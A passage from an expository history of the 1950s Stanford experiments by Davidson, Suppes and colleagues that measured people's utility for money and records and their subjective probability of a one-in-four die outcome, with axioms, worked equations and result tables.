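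- lose 4 cents on ZOJ, win 13 cents on ZEJ
- win 13 cents on ZOJ, lose 3 cents on ZEJ

If his utility is linear over these sums, the first choice shows that his subjective probability for ZOJ is at most 11/21 (0.524), and the second shows that it is at least 16/33 (0.485). The test therefore allows his probability to differ slightly from 1/2.

All nineteen students passed with all three dice. However, the series of offers that Davidson and colleagues print as typical has a small gap. In all four of its tests with the QUG and QUJ die, the right answer was the gamble with the better result on QUG, so a student with a strong liking for QUG would have passed them. With the other two dice, the right answer had its better result sometimes on one syllable and sometimes on the other.

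### Keeping luck out of the choices

The pilot sessions had also shown that students who won or lost several times in a row became hopeful or gloomy and began to choose differently. If the same syllable came up three times running, most of them temporarily thought it less likely to come up again. The experimenter therefore changed the die after every roll and varied the winning syllable at random.

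The experimenter also separated the choices from the rolls. After the first few bets, the student made three or four choices before rolling for any of them. When the experimenter was ready to measure utility, he said that only 25 or 30 choices remained and asked the student to make them all before rolling. There were usually more than twice as many, but nobody seemed to notice. The student couldn't change his choices later, so he was still choosing between real gambles.

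The students soon began ignoring the syllables and looked only at the four sums of money. After that, the experimenter waited until just before the roll to announce which syllable went with which sums. This probably did as much as the nonsense syllables to keep the event neutral, since a student can't favour QUG if he doesn't know what QUG will pay.

### Building the scale

The team wanted six sums of money equally spaced in utility for the student. From worst to best, they called them f, c, a, b, d and g. They fixed a as a loss of 4 cents, with a utility of −1, and b as a win of 6 cents, with a utility of 1, so each step was worth 2 units. They made the win slightly larger than the loss so that the offers as a whole would slightly favour most students and the sums would not be obviously symmetrical around zero.

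The experimenter then found the other four sums one at a time, using Ramsey's rule that two gambles on an event with subjective probability 1/2 are equally good when their prizes have the same total utility. In this table, "6 or c" means a gamble that pays 6 cents on one syllable and c cents on the other.

| The student is indifferent between | Equation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "6 or c" and losing 4 for certain | 1 + u(c) = −1 − 1 | u(c) = −3 |
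| "6 or −4" and "d or c" | 1 − 1 = u(d) − 3 | u(d) = 3 |
| "d or f" and "6 or c" | 3 + u(f) = 1 − 3 | u(f) = −5 |
| "g or f" and "6 or −4" | u(g) − 5 = 1 − 1 | u(g) = 5 |

For a student who always chose the higher actuarial value, the six sums would be ten cents apart: −24, −14, −4, 6, 16 and 26. Any other spacing means that a student's utility is not linear in money.

The Stanford method starts with one step in utility and marks off equal steps on either side of it, whereas Bradley's method uses repeated halving. The Stanford method needs only a few outcomes, but the experimenter can't choose them in advance.

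### Bounds in place of indifference

Mosteller and Nogee treated a man as indifferent to a bet if he accepted it half the time. That test wouldn't work here, because the Stanford students almost always made the same choice when offered the same pair of gambles again. Davidson and colleagues thought this was mainly because the offers were so simple. A cent was also large compared with the stakes, and the session lasted about two hours, while the Harvard experiment had gone on for months.

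They looked instead for the point at which a student switched between accepting and refusing a gamble. To avoid losing 4 cents for certain, Subject 1 would take a gamble that paid 6 cents or lost 10, but not one that paid 6 or lost 11, so his c was between −11 and −10 cents. He was being cautious, since the gamble he refused loses only 2.5 cents on average.

The uncertainty about c affects everything measured after it. The experimenter found a safe upper bound for d by using the lower value of c, which made the gamble worse and so increased the d that the student demanded. He found a safe lower bound by using the higher value of c. Subject 1's d was between 11 and 12 cents.

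The team's example of the next step has the same bounds as Subject 1. The student chooses between "12 or x" and "6 or −11", and the experimenter varies x:

| x | Student's choice |
|---|---|
| −16 | 12 or x |
| −20 | 6 or −11 |
| −18 | 6 or −11 |
| −17 | 12 or x |

The lower bound for f is therefore −18. We can check that this sum really has a utility of −5 or less. Twelve cents is worth at least 3, and losing 11 cents is worth at most −3. Since he preferred "6 or −11" to "12 or −18",

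u(−18) ≤ 1 − 3 − 3 = −5.

A similar series using 11 and −10 gives the upper bound, which was −15 for Subject 1. His g was between 14 and 18 cents.

The bounds get further apart as errors build up. For Subject 1, the bounds were one cent apart for c and four cents apart for g. For Subject 7, they were one cent apart for c and thirteen cents for g.

### The cross-checks

The steps so far could not show that the theory was wrong. Almost any student who prefers more money to less will switch at some point, so the experimenter can find values for c, d, f and g and draw a curve through them even if the student has no consistent utilities. The team had made this objection to Mosteller and Nogee's curves, so they tested each student's scale on further choices.

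If the six sums are equally spaced, there are thirteen pairs of options between which the student should be indifferent. The team used four to build the scale and another four to check it:

| The student should be indifferent between | Because |
|---|---|
| "6 or f" and "−4 or c" | 1 − 5 = −1 − 3 |
| "g or f" and "d or c" | 5 − 5 = 3 − 3 |
| "g or c" and "d or −4" | 5 − 3 = 3 − 1 |
| "g or −4" and "d or 6" | 5 − 1 = 3 + 1 |

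In each check, the experimenter measured one of the sums again as if it were unknown. In the first check, he measured c using f. If the student has a utility function and maximizes expected utility, the new bounds for c must contain the old ones, because the errors in f make the new measurement less exact. The student failed if any new pair of bounds did not contain the old pair.

The last check shows how these predictions can differ from those based on actuarial value. Subject 1 had to choose between "−4 or x" and "6 or 11". From his bounds, Davidson and colleagues predicted that he would take the first gamble if x was 18 cents or more and the second if x was 14 cents or less, and they made no prediction for sums in between. Someone who went by actuarial value would switch to the first gamble only when x reached 21 cents, because −4 + 21 = 6 + 11. Subject 1 switched somewhere between 14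 and 18 cents. His utilities imply that he should choose "−4 or 18", worth 7 cents on average, over "6 or 11", worth 8.5 cents.

The checks were easier to pass for students with wide bounds. Subject 7's d was between 7 and 14 cents, and his g was between 10 and 23. To pass half of the last check, he only had to prefer "14 or 7" to "10 or −4", as anyone who wants more money would. His passing is therefore weaker evidence than Subject 1's.

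The other five of the thirteen pairs matched a gamble with a guaranteed sum. The team left them out because liking or disliking gambling could distort the answers.

### Adjusting the first measurement

The team could not avoid guaranteed sums altogether, because they had used one to find c, and the rest of the scale depended on c. Suppose gambling itself is worth w to a student. He will then accept a c with a true utility of −3 − 2w instead of −3. The later steps compare gambles with gambles, so w cancels out, but the error in c carries over, giving d a true utility of 3 + 2w and f a true utility of −5 − 4w. When the experimenter measures c again in the first check, he finds a sum with a utility of −3 − 4w. If w is 0.1, c first comes out at −3.2 and then at −3.4.

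So if the second value of c was lower than the first, the experimenter concluded that the first was too low. He raised it by a cent, found d and f again, and repeated the check. If the second value was higher, he lowered the first.

He had to do this for a third of the students. One needed two adjustments and the others needed one. Davidson and colleagues took this as tentative evidence that a taste for gambling affects small bets less than people had often supposed. But the first check was hardly a test for these students, since the experimenter had changed the scale until they passed it, though they could still fail the other three checks.

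### The axioms of an equally spaced scale

Ramsey's axioms require infinitely many outcomes, which no experimenter can offer. Davidson and Suppes (1956), in *A Finitistic Axiomatization of Subjective Probability and Utility*, an article in the journal *Econometrica*, worked out a version of his theory for a finite set. The 1955 report has a closely related version with six axioms, in which all the gambles depend on the same half-believed event, E*:

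1. There are finitely many outcomes, and the person can rank them from best to worst without ties.
2. She is indifferent between "x if E*, y if not" and "y if E*, x if not". This is the swap test.
3. If one gamble is exactly as good as another, the second is exactly as good as the first.
4. If one gamble is exactly as good as a second, and the second is exactly as good as a third, then the first is exactly as good as the third.
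5. If two gambles are equally good and one has the better prize when E* happens, the other has the better prize when it doesn't.
6. If y is the next outcome below x, and v is the next outcome below u, then she is indifferent between "x if E*, v if not" and "u if E*, y if not". In other words, the step from x to y is equal to the step from u to v.

A reasonable person might not satisfy the sixth axiom for the sums 1 cent, 2 cents and 5 dollars. The experimenter has to find sums that do satisfy it.

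The theorem is that if a person's preferences satisfy these axioms, we can give each outcome a number so that outcomes she prefers have higher numbers and she is indifferent between two gambles on E* exactly when the numbers for their outcomes have the same sum. Any two such assignments differ only in their zero and unit, so the numbers form an interval scale.

The *Econometrica* version avoids the difficulty over c by excluding sums received for certain. It needs at least five outcomes to give an interval scale. With only four, equal spacing requires just one comparison, between a gamble on the best and worst outcomes and a gamble on the two middle ones. The utilities 0, 1, 2 and 3 pass this test because 0 + 3 = 1 + 2. But 0, 1, 5 and 6 also pass, because 0 + 6 = 1 + 5, even though the middle step is four times as large as the others. A fifth outcome adds comparisons that force all the steps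 to be equal.

Davidson and Suppes point out that anyone who satisfies Ramsey's axioms also satisfies theirs, but not the other way round. They accepted a weaker theory because an experimenter could test it with a limited number of choices. Their remaining axioms concern events other than E*.

### The utility curves

Fifteen of the nineteen students passed the checks. Here are the bounds for three of them, in cents:

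| Utility | If utility were linear | Subject 1 | Subject 8 | Subject 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −24 | −18 to −15 | −25 to −21 | −35 to −29 |
| −3 | −14 | −11 to −10 | −14 to −13 | −12 to −11 |
| −1 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 16 | 11 to 12 | 14 to 17 | 16 to 18 |
| 5 | 26 | 14 to 18 | 23 to 28 | 43 to 50 |

Subject 8 is one of three of the fifteen students whose choices were consistent with utility that is linear in money. The experiment produced four pairs of bounds for each student, and only twenty of the sixty pairs included the linear value.

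Subject 1's utility curve is flatter in the middle than on either side. Raising his utility by 2 units takes 10 cents in the middle, from −4 to 6 cents, but only 5 or 6 cents just above that range and 6 or 7 cents just below it. He would therefore accept a lower average payoff to avoid a small loss, and also to have a chance of a larger win.

According to Moscati, ten students had curves like this one, and two had curves of the opposite shape. The two exceptions, Subjects 2 and 9, took risks with the largest losses and were cautious about the largest wins, but they weren't exact opposites of the others, because like most of the students they would pay to avoid the smaller loss, c. No student was consistently cautious or consistently adventurous across the whole range.

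Whether a point is above or below the straight line depends on which two sums the experimenter fixes in advance. If the team had fixed c and a instead of a and b, the same choices would have placed the points differently relative to the line, so Davidson and colleagues compared the slopes of different parts of each curve. Over the range from c to b, nine of the fifteen curves showed clear caution and none showed adventurousness. Over the range from a to d, ten showed adventurousness and none showed clear caution. Mosteller and Nogee's curves had similar changes of slope over roughly the same sums, although they used a very different method.

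### The students who failed

Two of the four students who failed had not wanted to gamble with their pay and would rather have done the stapling. Davidson and colleagues later thought it had been a mistake to persuade them. The other two were very tense. They asked for advice, said they had no system, and seemed to know they were choosing erratically.

A failed check shows only that no utility function fits all of a student's choices within the measured bounds, so we can't say which choices were mistakes. The fault may lie in an early choice the experimenter used to build the scale.

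The team treated each student as a separate experiment and did not try to draw a representative sample. The result therefore shows that the method can work for some people in these conditions, but not that it would work for about four-fifths of the population.

### The retests

The team measured eight of the fifteen students again a few days to several weeks later. The experimenter gave no hint of their earlier choices, yet three students reproduced all their earlier bounds exactly. Two of the eight came back for a third session, and both reproduced the bounds from their second.

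Davidson and colleagues compared the bounds for c, d, f and g from each pair of sessions, which gave 48 comparisons. The old and new bounds overlapped in 42 of them and were identical in 23.

These totals make the results look slightly better than they were. For the two students with three sessions, the third was identical to the second, so comparing it with the first only repeated an earlier comparison. Between the first and second sessions alone, the bounds overlapped in 26 of 32 cases and were identical in 14.

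Four of the six failures to overlap came from Subject 4, a foreign student who had some difficulty with English. In his first session, he was one of the three subjects whose utility appeared linear. In the second, his value of c moved from between −15 and −14 cents to between −8 and −7 cents, and his other values also changed a great deal. The other two failures came from different students, and each missed by one cent.

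Moscati says that the team retested ten students and that nine had very similar curves both times. The 1955 report lists eight retested students, seven of whom gave substantially consistent results. Moscati's figures are probably for repeat sessions, since the eight students had ten between them and only one of these gave a very different curve.

Moscati treats these sessions as the Stanford counterpart to Mosteller and Nogee's predictions about more complicated bets. The cross-checks are a closer counterpart, because they used a student's utilities to predict new choices. The retests instead showed that most of the curves were fairly stable over time.

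### What the experimenters thought was wrong with the method

Davidson and colleagues traced many of the method's faults to its need for outcomes that are equally spaced in utility. The experimenter has to search for such outcomes, so he can't simply pick three and measure how much someone values them. The search is practical with money but difficult with most other things.

The experimenter also has to search in a fixed order. Each offer depends on earlier answers, so he must do calculations during the session, and the student can see that his choices affect the later offers. A shrewd student might hold out for a larger d, hoping to see larger prizes later. Several offers in a row differ in only one sum, so it is fairly obvious that the experimenter is looking for the point where the student will switch. The team tried to disguise this in the pilot sessions, but every effective disguise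 took too long.

For the same reason, different students received different offers, which may explain some of the differences between their curves. The experimenter also knew which answers would confirm the theory while he was asking the questions. Davidson and colleagues wanted a method that let the experimenter choose the outcomes beforehand and give everyone the same offers in random order, without knowing which answers the theory required. *Experimental Measurement of Utility by Use of a Linear Programming Model* (Davidson and Suppes, 1956) presents a second design, intended to measure utility for outcomes other than money.

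In 1957 the decision theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa called the experiment "the most elegant in the area", as Moscati reports, but they thought nobody could use such measurements in ordinary life. Suppes said in a 1961 radio programme, the University of Michigan Broadcasting Service's *Behavioral science research; The decision process*, that by the autumn of 1955 he had become dissatisfied with theories that take people's beliefs and values as given and don't explain how they acquire them.

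The method of bounds also requires people to make the same choice whenever they face the same two options. The Stanford students did so during a single session with simple bets and delayed payment, but the team doubted that people would be as consistent in less controlled conditions. *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (Davidson and Marschak, 1958) starts from the fact that people often choose differently when nothing relevant seems to have changed. Mosteller and Nogee's definition of indifference allows for such inconsistency, and the Stanford team thought it better in that respect. But the team found it hard to specify which results would confirm an interval scale if the experimenter could observe only how often a person chose each option.

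## The Stanford experiment: measuring the probability of a one-in-four event

Once the experimenter knew a student's utilities, he could take Ramsey's last step and measure how likely the student thought some other event was. Davidson and colleagues tried this with one event and seven of the fifteen students whose utility curves they had found. They described it as the first attempt to measure subjective probability from people's actual choices using utilities found by experiment. Clyde Coombs and J. E. Milholland had already tested both utility and subjective probability, but had not relied only on real decisions involving risk.

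### The four-sided die

The team had a new die made with two opposite ends rounded, so that it could land on only four sides. Each of these four sides had its own nonsense syllable: ZEJ, WUH, XEQ or VAF. The student could bet on one syllable or on "the field", which meant any of the other three.

The experimenter told the student that the die was as fair as a die can be and that the field would obviously come up more often than ZEJ. He gave this choice as an example:

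- win 18 cents on ZEJ, lose 4 cents on the field
- lose 12 cents on ZEJ, win 6 cents on the field

If ZEJ has a one-in-four chance, both gambles pay 1.5 cents on average. The student then played three or four practice rounds without money to get used to a game that was no longer fifty-fifty.

If the first session ran out of time, the team hired the student for another session. They began it by repeating many of the earlier offers, and if his choices had changed, they measured his utilities again.

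### From a switching point to a probability

The experimenter already had the six sums f, c, a, b, d and g, with utilities of −5, −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5, where a was a loss of 4 cents and b a win of 6. He now offered a choice between these gambles and varied x until the student switched:

- d if ZEJ comes up, x if the field does
- c if ZEJ comes up, b if the field does

Write s for the student's subjective probability of ZEJ and x for the utility of the sum at which he is indifferent. Then

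3s + (1 − s)x = −3s + (1 − s) × 1.

Collecting the terms in s gives 6s = (1 − s)(1 − x), and therefore

s = (1 − x) / (7 − x).

If the student thinks ZEJ has a one-in-four chance, x must be −1, which is a loss of 4 cents. The first gamble then gives him a prize three steps better on his utility scale if ZEJ comes up, and one step worse if it doesn't. The gain and loss balance only if he thinks ZEJ is three times as likely to fail to come up as to come up. A student who thinks ZEJ has less than a one-in-four chance will want a better sum for when it doesn't come up before he takes the first gamble.

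Suppose he switches at a loss of 2 cents. The team had not measured the utility of this sum, so they estimated it by drawing a straight line between the nearest sums they had measured, −4 and 6 cents. A loss of 2 cents is a fifth of the way from −4 to 6, so its utility is −0.6 and s is 1.6/7.6, or about 0.21. Near this point, moving the switching point by one cent changes s by about 0.02.

The calculation assumes that the student's subjective probabilities for ZEJ and the field add up to 1. We can infer only their ratio from his indifference. If we doubled both numbers, he would still be indifferent between the same gambles, so we can't test the assumption by having him choose between gambles on ZEJ and the field.

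The experimenter knew c and d only to within a few cents, so he found a lower and an upper bound for s, as he had for the sums of money. In *The Measurement of Belief*, Suppes (1974) later proposed a theory of inexact measurement that gives events upper and lower probabilities.

### Three measurements of one belief

As with the utility scale, one switching point proves little, because the formula turns any switching point into a number. The test is whether different prizes give the same s, as Ramsey assumed and as Davidson and Suppes required in one of their axioms.

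The team therefore measured s with three sets of prizes:

| Test | The student chooses between | Formula | Switching point if s is 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two gambles | "d if ZEJ, x if the field" and "c if ZEJ, b if the field" | s = (1 − x) / (7 − x) | lose 4 cents |
| Sure loss | "g if ZEJ, c if the field" and x for certain | s = (3 + x) / 8 | lose 4 cents |
| Sure win | "f if ZEJ, d if the field" and x for certain | s = (3 − x) / 8 | win 6 cents |

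For a student who thinks ZEJ has a one-in-four chance, each test balances three steps of utility on ZEJ against one step on the field. But ZEJ brings the largest win in the sure-loss test and the largest loss in the sure-win test, so a student who thinks an outcome is more likely because he hopes for it would give a higher s in the sure-loss test.

Each switching point in the last column is a sum whose utility the experimenter had fixed in advance, so the straight-line estimates can't put a student on the wrong side of 0.25. If he demands more than −4 cents in the two-gamble test, his s is below 0.25, and the shape of his utility curve between −4 and 6 cents affects only how far below.

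Using guaranteed sums was a weaker choice, since the team had avoided them when checking the utility scale. Suppose gambling itself is worth w to a student. The sure-loss test then gives s + w/8 and the sure-win test gives s − w/8, while the two-gamble test is unaffected. If w is 0.1, the error is only about 0.01 in each direction, but a stronger taste for gambling could make the three results disagree. The team could have replaced the sure loss with a choice between "g if ZEJ, f if the field" and "a if ZEJ, c if the field", which also balances three steps against one.

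### The results

All seven students had a switching point for each set of prizes. For five of them, the three pairs of bounds had some values in common, so a single subjective probability could explain all their choices:

| Student | Two gambles | Sure loss | Sure win | Values common to all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject 3 | 0.23 to 0.36 | 0.16 to 0.32 | 0.13 to 0.27 | 0.23 to 0.27 |
| Subject 5 | 0.19 to 0.21 | 0.10 to 0.25 | 0.13 to 0.27 | 0.19 to 0.21 |
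| Subject 6 | 0.17 to 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.18 | 0.14 to 0.25 | 0.17 to 0.18 |
| Subject 7 | 0.09 to 0.23 | 0.13 to 0.26 | 0.00 to 0.27 | 0.13 to 0.23 |
| Subject 9 | 0.20 to 0.24 | 0.21 to 0.26 | 0.15 to 0.24 | 0.21 to 0.24 |
| Subject 12 | 0.41 to 1.00 | 0.28 to 0.67 | 0.16 to 0.35 | none |
| Subject 14 | 0.20 to 0.21 | 0.25 to 0.30 | 0.08 to 0.22 | none |

For four of the five successful students, the common values all lie below the objective probability of 0.25. The midpoints of the five ranges average 0.206.

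These students all passed, but the test was easier for some than for others. Subject 7's bounds in the sure-win test were 0.00 and 0.27, a range wide enough to overlap with almost any plausible result from the other two tests. Subject 5's results are stronger evidence, because his two-gamble bounds are only 0.02 apart and lie within both of his other ranges.

The conclusion that students thought ZEJ less likely than one in four also depends on combining the tests. For Subjects 5, 6 and 7, only one of the three tests rules out 0.25, and for Subject 9 two do. Combining them is legitimate if each student has one fixed probability and the bounds are sound, but a mistaken choice in one test could then decide the result. The switching point that corresponds to the average of 0.206 is only about 2 cents from the one that would give 0.25.

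### The two failures

Subject 14's results from the two-gamble and sure-win tests agree, but his sure-loss result is too high to be consistent with either. Subject 12's sure-loss bounds overlap with both his two-gamble bounds and his sure-win bounds, but those two do not overlap with each other.

A liking for gambling might explain Subject 14's results. If gambling was worth about a cent and a half to him, correcting for it would lower his sure-loss bounds and raise his sure-win bounds enough for the bounds from all three tests to include 0.21. Wishful thinking could also push the sure-loss and sure-win results apart in the same direction, and three tests are too few to tell which explanation is right.

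This explanation fits subject 12 less well. He would have to value gambling at nearly two and a half cents, and even then his subjective probability for a one-in-four event would be at least 0.41. His utilities had also shifted between sessions. The sum with a utility of −3 was between −12 and −11 cents in the first session and between −14 and −13 cents in the second. He may have been less settled in his choices than the others.

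Leaving these two students out lowers the average subjective probability, calculated from the midpoints of each student's three ranges, from about 0.24 for all seven students to about 0.20 for the five successful ones. The difference is mainly due to Subject 12. There is good reason to exclude him, since a student who fails the test has no single subjective probability to average, but the lower figure then describes only people whose choices fit the theory.

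Davidson and colleagues said that they included the probability results mainly to illustrate the method, and that the results "cannot be considered of much importance in themselves". This seems right, because even if students were equally likely to underestimate and overestimate ZEJ, four ranges that excluded 0.25 would all fall below it one time in sixteen. The five successes show that an experimenter can carry out all of Ramsey's steps with real people and sometimes get consistent answers, but they are poor evidence about how people in general judge a one-in-four chance. Moscati reports that the economists Daniel Ellsberg and Kenneth Arrow doubted whether the utility measurements would carry over to other situations, such as bets for larger sums. The same doubt applies to probabilities calculated from those utilities.

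### Comparison with the earlier experiments

Davidson and colleagues nevertheless found it suggestive that Preston and Baratta, who assumed linear utility, had calculated a similar subjective probability, 0.195, for an event with an objective probability of 0.25.

Mosteller and Nogee's results suggest the opposite. Davidson and colleagues say that the two "seem to have found" no subjective probability below 0.25 for a one-in-four event. But none of the seven hands in the main part of Mosteller and Nogee's experiment had exactly this chance of winning. The nearest were 33.22 percent and 16.67 percent, so the comparison probably relies on interpolating between them.

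The three experiments used different games and different ways of finding indifference, and only the Stanford one measured utility before calculating probability, so their results may differ for reasons other than the subjects' beliefs. The Stanford students' utilities were mostly not linear, and the two groups may have had different beliefs, so the similarity between 0.206 and 0.195 isn't evidence that Preston and Baratta's assumption was harmless.

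### Probabilities that need not add up

In ordinary probability theory, if two events can't both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. This property is called additivity. On a fair four-sided die, ZEJ and WUH each have a probability of 1/4, so "ZEJ or WUH" has a probability of 1/2.

The Stanford theory requires less. A person's subjective probabilities can't be negative, and a certain event must have a probability of 1. There are two further conditions:

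- An event and its opposite have probabilities that add up to 1.
- If one event can't happen without another, the second is at least as probable as the first. "ZEJ or WUH", for example, can't be less probable than ZEJ.

The second condition assumes that the person notices the connection between the events. Davidson and Suppes suggest a weaker axiom that drops this condition for cases in which she might not.

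A student could satisfy all of this with a probability of 0.2 for ZEJ, 0.2 for WUH and 0.5 for "ZEJ or WUH". Davidson and colleagues allowed this partly because they had seen some experimental evidence that people's choices are less likely to satisfy additivity than the other conditions. They wanted a theory that fitted most people, so that an experimenter could first measure someone's probabilities and then test whether they were additive.

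They also had a mathematical reason for not requiring that probabilities always add up. With a finite set of equally spaced outcomes, a person can balance a difference of n steps on an event only against a whole number of steps, m, on its opposite. The event then has a probability of m/(m + n). With four outcomes, the largest difference is three steps, so m and n can't exceed 3. Under the theory, one event could have a probability of 1/4 and another 2/5, but no event could have their sum, 13/20.

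This reason applies more directly to the finite theory in *Econometrica* than to the experiment. To calculate values such as 0.21, the team had to estimate utilities for sums between those they had measured, so their 1955 axioms for probability allow utility to take every value in an interval. They conceded in the report that this departed seriously from the empirical approach of the rest of the work.

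Davidson and Suppes took their theory to show that subjective probabilities can violate the addition law without any logical problem, contrary to a view they found in Edwards's work. Ramsey had derived that law from a person's preferences, but he used options with three possible prizes, which connect the person's beliefs about different events. Each Stanford gamble has only two prizes, one if an event happens and one if it doesn't. A student could therefore satisfy the Stanford axioms and still lose money to the kind of bettor Ramsey described. If his subjective probability for each of the four syllables were 0.206, and his utility were linear over the sums involved, he would be willing to sell four tickets, each paying a dollar on a different syllable, for about 82 cents in all. He would then owe a dollar whichever syllable came up.

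We don't know whether any of the students had such beliefs. One who gave ZEJ a probability of 0.206 may have thought another syllable more likely, in which case the four could still add up to 1. Davidson and colleagues did not assume that a student gives the same subjective probability to events with the same objective probability. To find out, they would have had to measure his belief in WUH, XEQ and VAF as well.

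## Follow-up experiments at Stanford, 1957 to 1959

After the 1954 experiment, Davidson, Suppes and several colleagues ran four more studies. They kept the nonsense-syllable dice but offered records as prizes, allowed for inconsistency in people's choices, and measured the taste for gambling that the first design had tried to cancel out.

### Records as prizes

Davidson and Suppes devised a new way of calculating utilities that let them choose the outcomes in advance instead of searching for equally spaced ones. They tried it on long-playing records. The experiment became Chapter III of *Decision Making*, the team's 1957 book.

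The experimenters picked ten students at random from a Stanford music class, and seven completed all three sessions. In the first session, the experimenter chose six records that the student didn't own, and the student ranked them by choosing one from every pair. After some small bets to check that the student had no favourite syllable, the student made 55 choices in random order. At the end, the student drew a number from a hat to decide which choice would count, and kept the record that choice produced.

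The ranking could not settle 35 of these choices. Suppose a student ranks four records, from best to worst, as Handel, Monteverdi, Beethoven and Berlioz. She might or might not prefer a gamble on "Handel or Berlioz" to one on "Monteverdi or Beethoven". If the event is half-believed and she chooses the first gamble, then

u(Handel) + u(Berlioz) ≥ u(Monteverdi) + u(Beethoven).

The 35 choices gave 35 inequalities of this kind for six unknown utilities, and these inequalities rarely had a solution. Davidson and Suppes therefore added an allowance for error, θ, to the chosen option's side of each inequality. They used linear programming, a method for minimizing a quantity subject to linear inequalities, to find the smallest θ that made a solution possible. They also required every step between neighbouring records to be at least 1, because otherwise the utilities and θ could all shrink towards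 zero.

For example, suppose the student makes two choices that conflict:

- She takes Beethoven for certain over "Handel or Berlioz", so 2u(Beethoven) ≥ u(Handel) + u(Berlioz).
- She takes "Handel or Berlioz" over "Monteverdi or Beethoven", so u(Handel) + u(Berlioz) ≥ u(Monteverdi) + u(Beethoven).

Together, these two inequalities imply that she likes Beethoven at least as much as Monteverdi, which contradicts her ranking. If we add θ to the left side of both, they imply only that 2θ is at least the step from Beethoven to Monteverdi. That step is at least 1, so θ must be at least ½. Utilities of 0, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, from Berlioz up to Handel, achieve this minimum.

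Davidson and Suppes treated θ as a threshold. If the totals for two options differ by more than θ, the student should always choose the better one. If they differ by less, the choice is partly chance, but a larger difference should not make the student choose the better option less often.

A large enough θ can accommodate any student's inconsistencies, so the calculation produces utilities for everyone. The 1954 team, by contrast, had accepted a scale only after it passed the cross-checks. Davidson and Suppes therefore had to test the new utilities by predicting further choices. In the second session they measured the utilities of four new records and two from the first session. The two shared records let them convert one scale into the other, much as the freezing and boiling points of water let us convert Celsius into Fahrenheit. In the third session they offered new combinations, using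 three records from each earlier session.

The seven students made 385 choices in the third session:

| Basis of prediction | Right | Wrong | No prediction | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities, with the threshold | 133 | 55 | 197 | 71% |
| Utilities, ignoring the threshold | 254 | 126 | 5 | 67% |
| Earlier rankings only | 90 | 46 | 249 | 66% |

Davidson and Suppes point out that they had picked the offers that were hardest to predict. Even so, the utilities were only slightly more accurate than the rankings, and this advantage came from two students. For the other five, the utilities with the threshold were right 60 percent of the time and the rankings 62 percent. Measuring utility was useful mainly because it allowed more predictions.

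One difficulty was that the students' tastes changed. Only one of the seven ranked the records consistently across all three sessions. Her utilities predicted 48 of her 55 choices when Davidson and Suppes ignored the threshold. Another student ranked Handel's violin sonatas first but said her opinion was in flux because she had heard some Handel sonatas the night before. A third decided halfway through a session that she now liked Bartók better than Bach. The experimenters had expected serious music students to have settled preferences, but musical tastes are probably less stable than a preference for more money.

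The calculation may also have distorted the utilities. Most of the steps in the first session were exactly 1, the smallest value allowed, and Davidson and Suppes doubted that the students' tastes were so evenly spaced. Usually many sets of utilities fitted equally well, and they used the first one they found because their computing power was limited.

### A threshold that multiplies

Davidson and Suppes noticed that their threshold gave absurd results with money. Suppes and Walsh (1959), in *A Non-Linear Model for the Experimental Measurement of Utility*, give an example in which someone's utilities are 49 for winning 50 cents, 46 for winning 45 cents, −47 for losing 45 cents and −51 for losing 50 cents, with a θ of 8. She has to choose between these gambles:

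- win 50 cents on ZOJ, lose 45 cents on ZEJ
- win 45 cents on ZOJ, lose 50 cents on ZEJ

The first gamble is 5 cents better however the die lands. But the utilities add up to 2 for the first gamble and −5 for the second, a difference of 7. Since this is less than 8, the theory implies that she will sometimes choose the second. Suppes and Walsh call this a violation of the sure-thing principle, which they take to mean that nobody should choose an option that is never better than another and sometimes worse.

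Their remedy was to multiply instead of adding. Let x, z, w and y be four sums from largest to smallest. Someone choosing between "x or y" and "z or w" is in effect comparing the step from z up to x with the step from y up to w. If she chooses "x or y", Suppes and Walsh require only that

η × (u(x) − u(z)) ≥ u(w) − u(y),

where η is at least 1. They then look for the smallest η that fits all her choices. A perfectly consistent person has an η of 1. If her η is 1.9, one step may be almost twice as large as the other before her choice becomes certain.

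No positive value of η is consistent with the absurd choice, because the woman would choose the gamble that is 5 cents worse only if −3η ≥ 4. Changing the unit of utility also doesn't change η, so we can use η to compare how consistent different people are.

Suppes and Walsh tested the model on eight sailors from Moffett Field, a nearby air base. Each sailor first made 42 choices involving seven sums from −39 to 42 cents, none of which was guaranteed. They used these choices to calculate his utilities and his η, and then predicted 70 further choices involving many other sums. They estimated the utility of each unmeasured sum by drawing a straight line between the nearest measured ones.

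For three of the sailors η was 1.9, and the thresholds were so wide that the utilities gave clear predictions for only 181 of the 560 new choices. Of these, 128 were right. Suppes and Walsh then ignored η and compared the utilities with actuarial value:

| Basis of prediction | Right | Wrong | Ties | Share right, excluding ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities | 306 | 222 | 32 | 58.0% |
| Actuarial value | 257 | 191 | 112 | 57.4% |

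Suppes and Walsh conclude that the utilities predicted better than actuarial value, and their statistical test supports this, but they acknowledge that the result was mainly due to one sailor. His utilities gave 61 correct predictions and 8 wrong ones, while actuarial value gave 31 correct and 25 wrong. For the other seven sailors combined, the utilities gave correct predictions in 53 percent of the cases that weren't ties, and actuarial value in 58 percent.

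The predictions about inconsistency also failed. Within the threshold, a sailor should have chosen the better option more often as the ratio between the two steps increased, but only the sailor whose choices had been predicted well came close to doing so. Davidson and Suppes had found better support for similar assumptions with the music students, although they appear to have compared the choices with utilities calculated from those same choices.

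### The utility of gambling

In a technical report with the same title, an earlier version of the sailors study, Suppes and Walsh (1957) suggest that men with a large η may have been enjoying the gamble. Such a man might sometimes choose a gamble with prizes worth 18 and −10 units over one with prizes worth 7 and 5, which has a higher expected utility, because he likes the chance of getting 18. The same sailors had spent the middle two of their six sessions in an experiment on this question.

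Royden, Suppes and Walsh believed that *A Model for the Experimental Measurement of the Utility of Gambling* (1959) described the first systematic attempt to measure the utility of gambling. They offered each person a gamble on an event that the person considered as likely to happen as not, and found the guaranteed sum that he or she liked exactly as much. They defined the utility of gambling for that gamble as this sum minus its average payoff. For example, a gamble that wins 40 cents or loses 20 cents pays 10 cents on average. If someone finds it exactly as good as 7 cents for certain, the utility of gambling is −3 cents. They hypothesized that people choose the option with the highest total of average payoff and utility of gambling.

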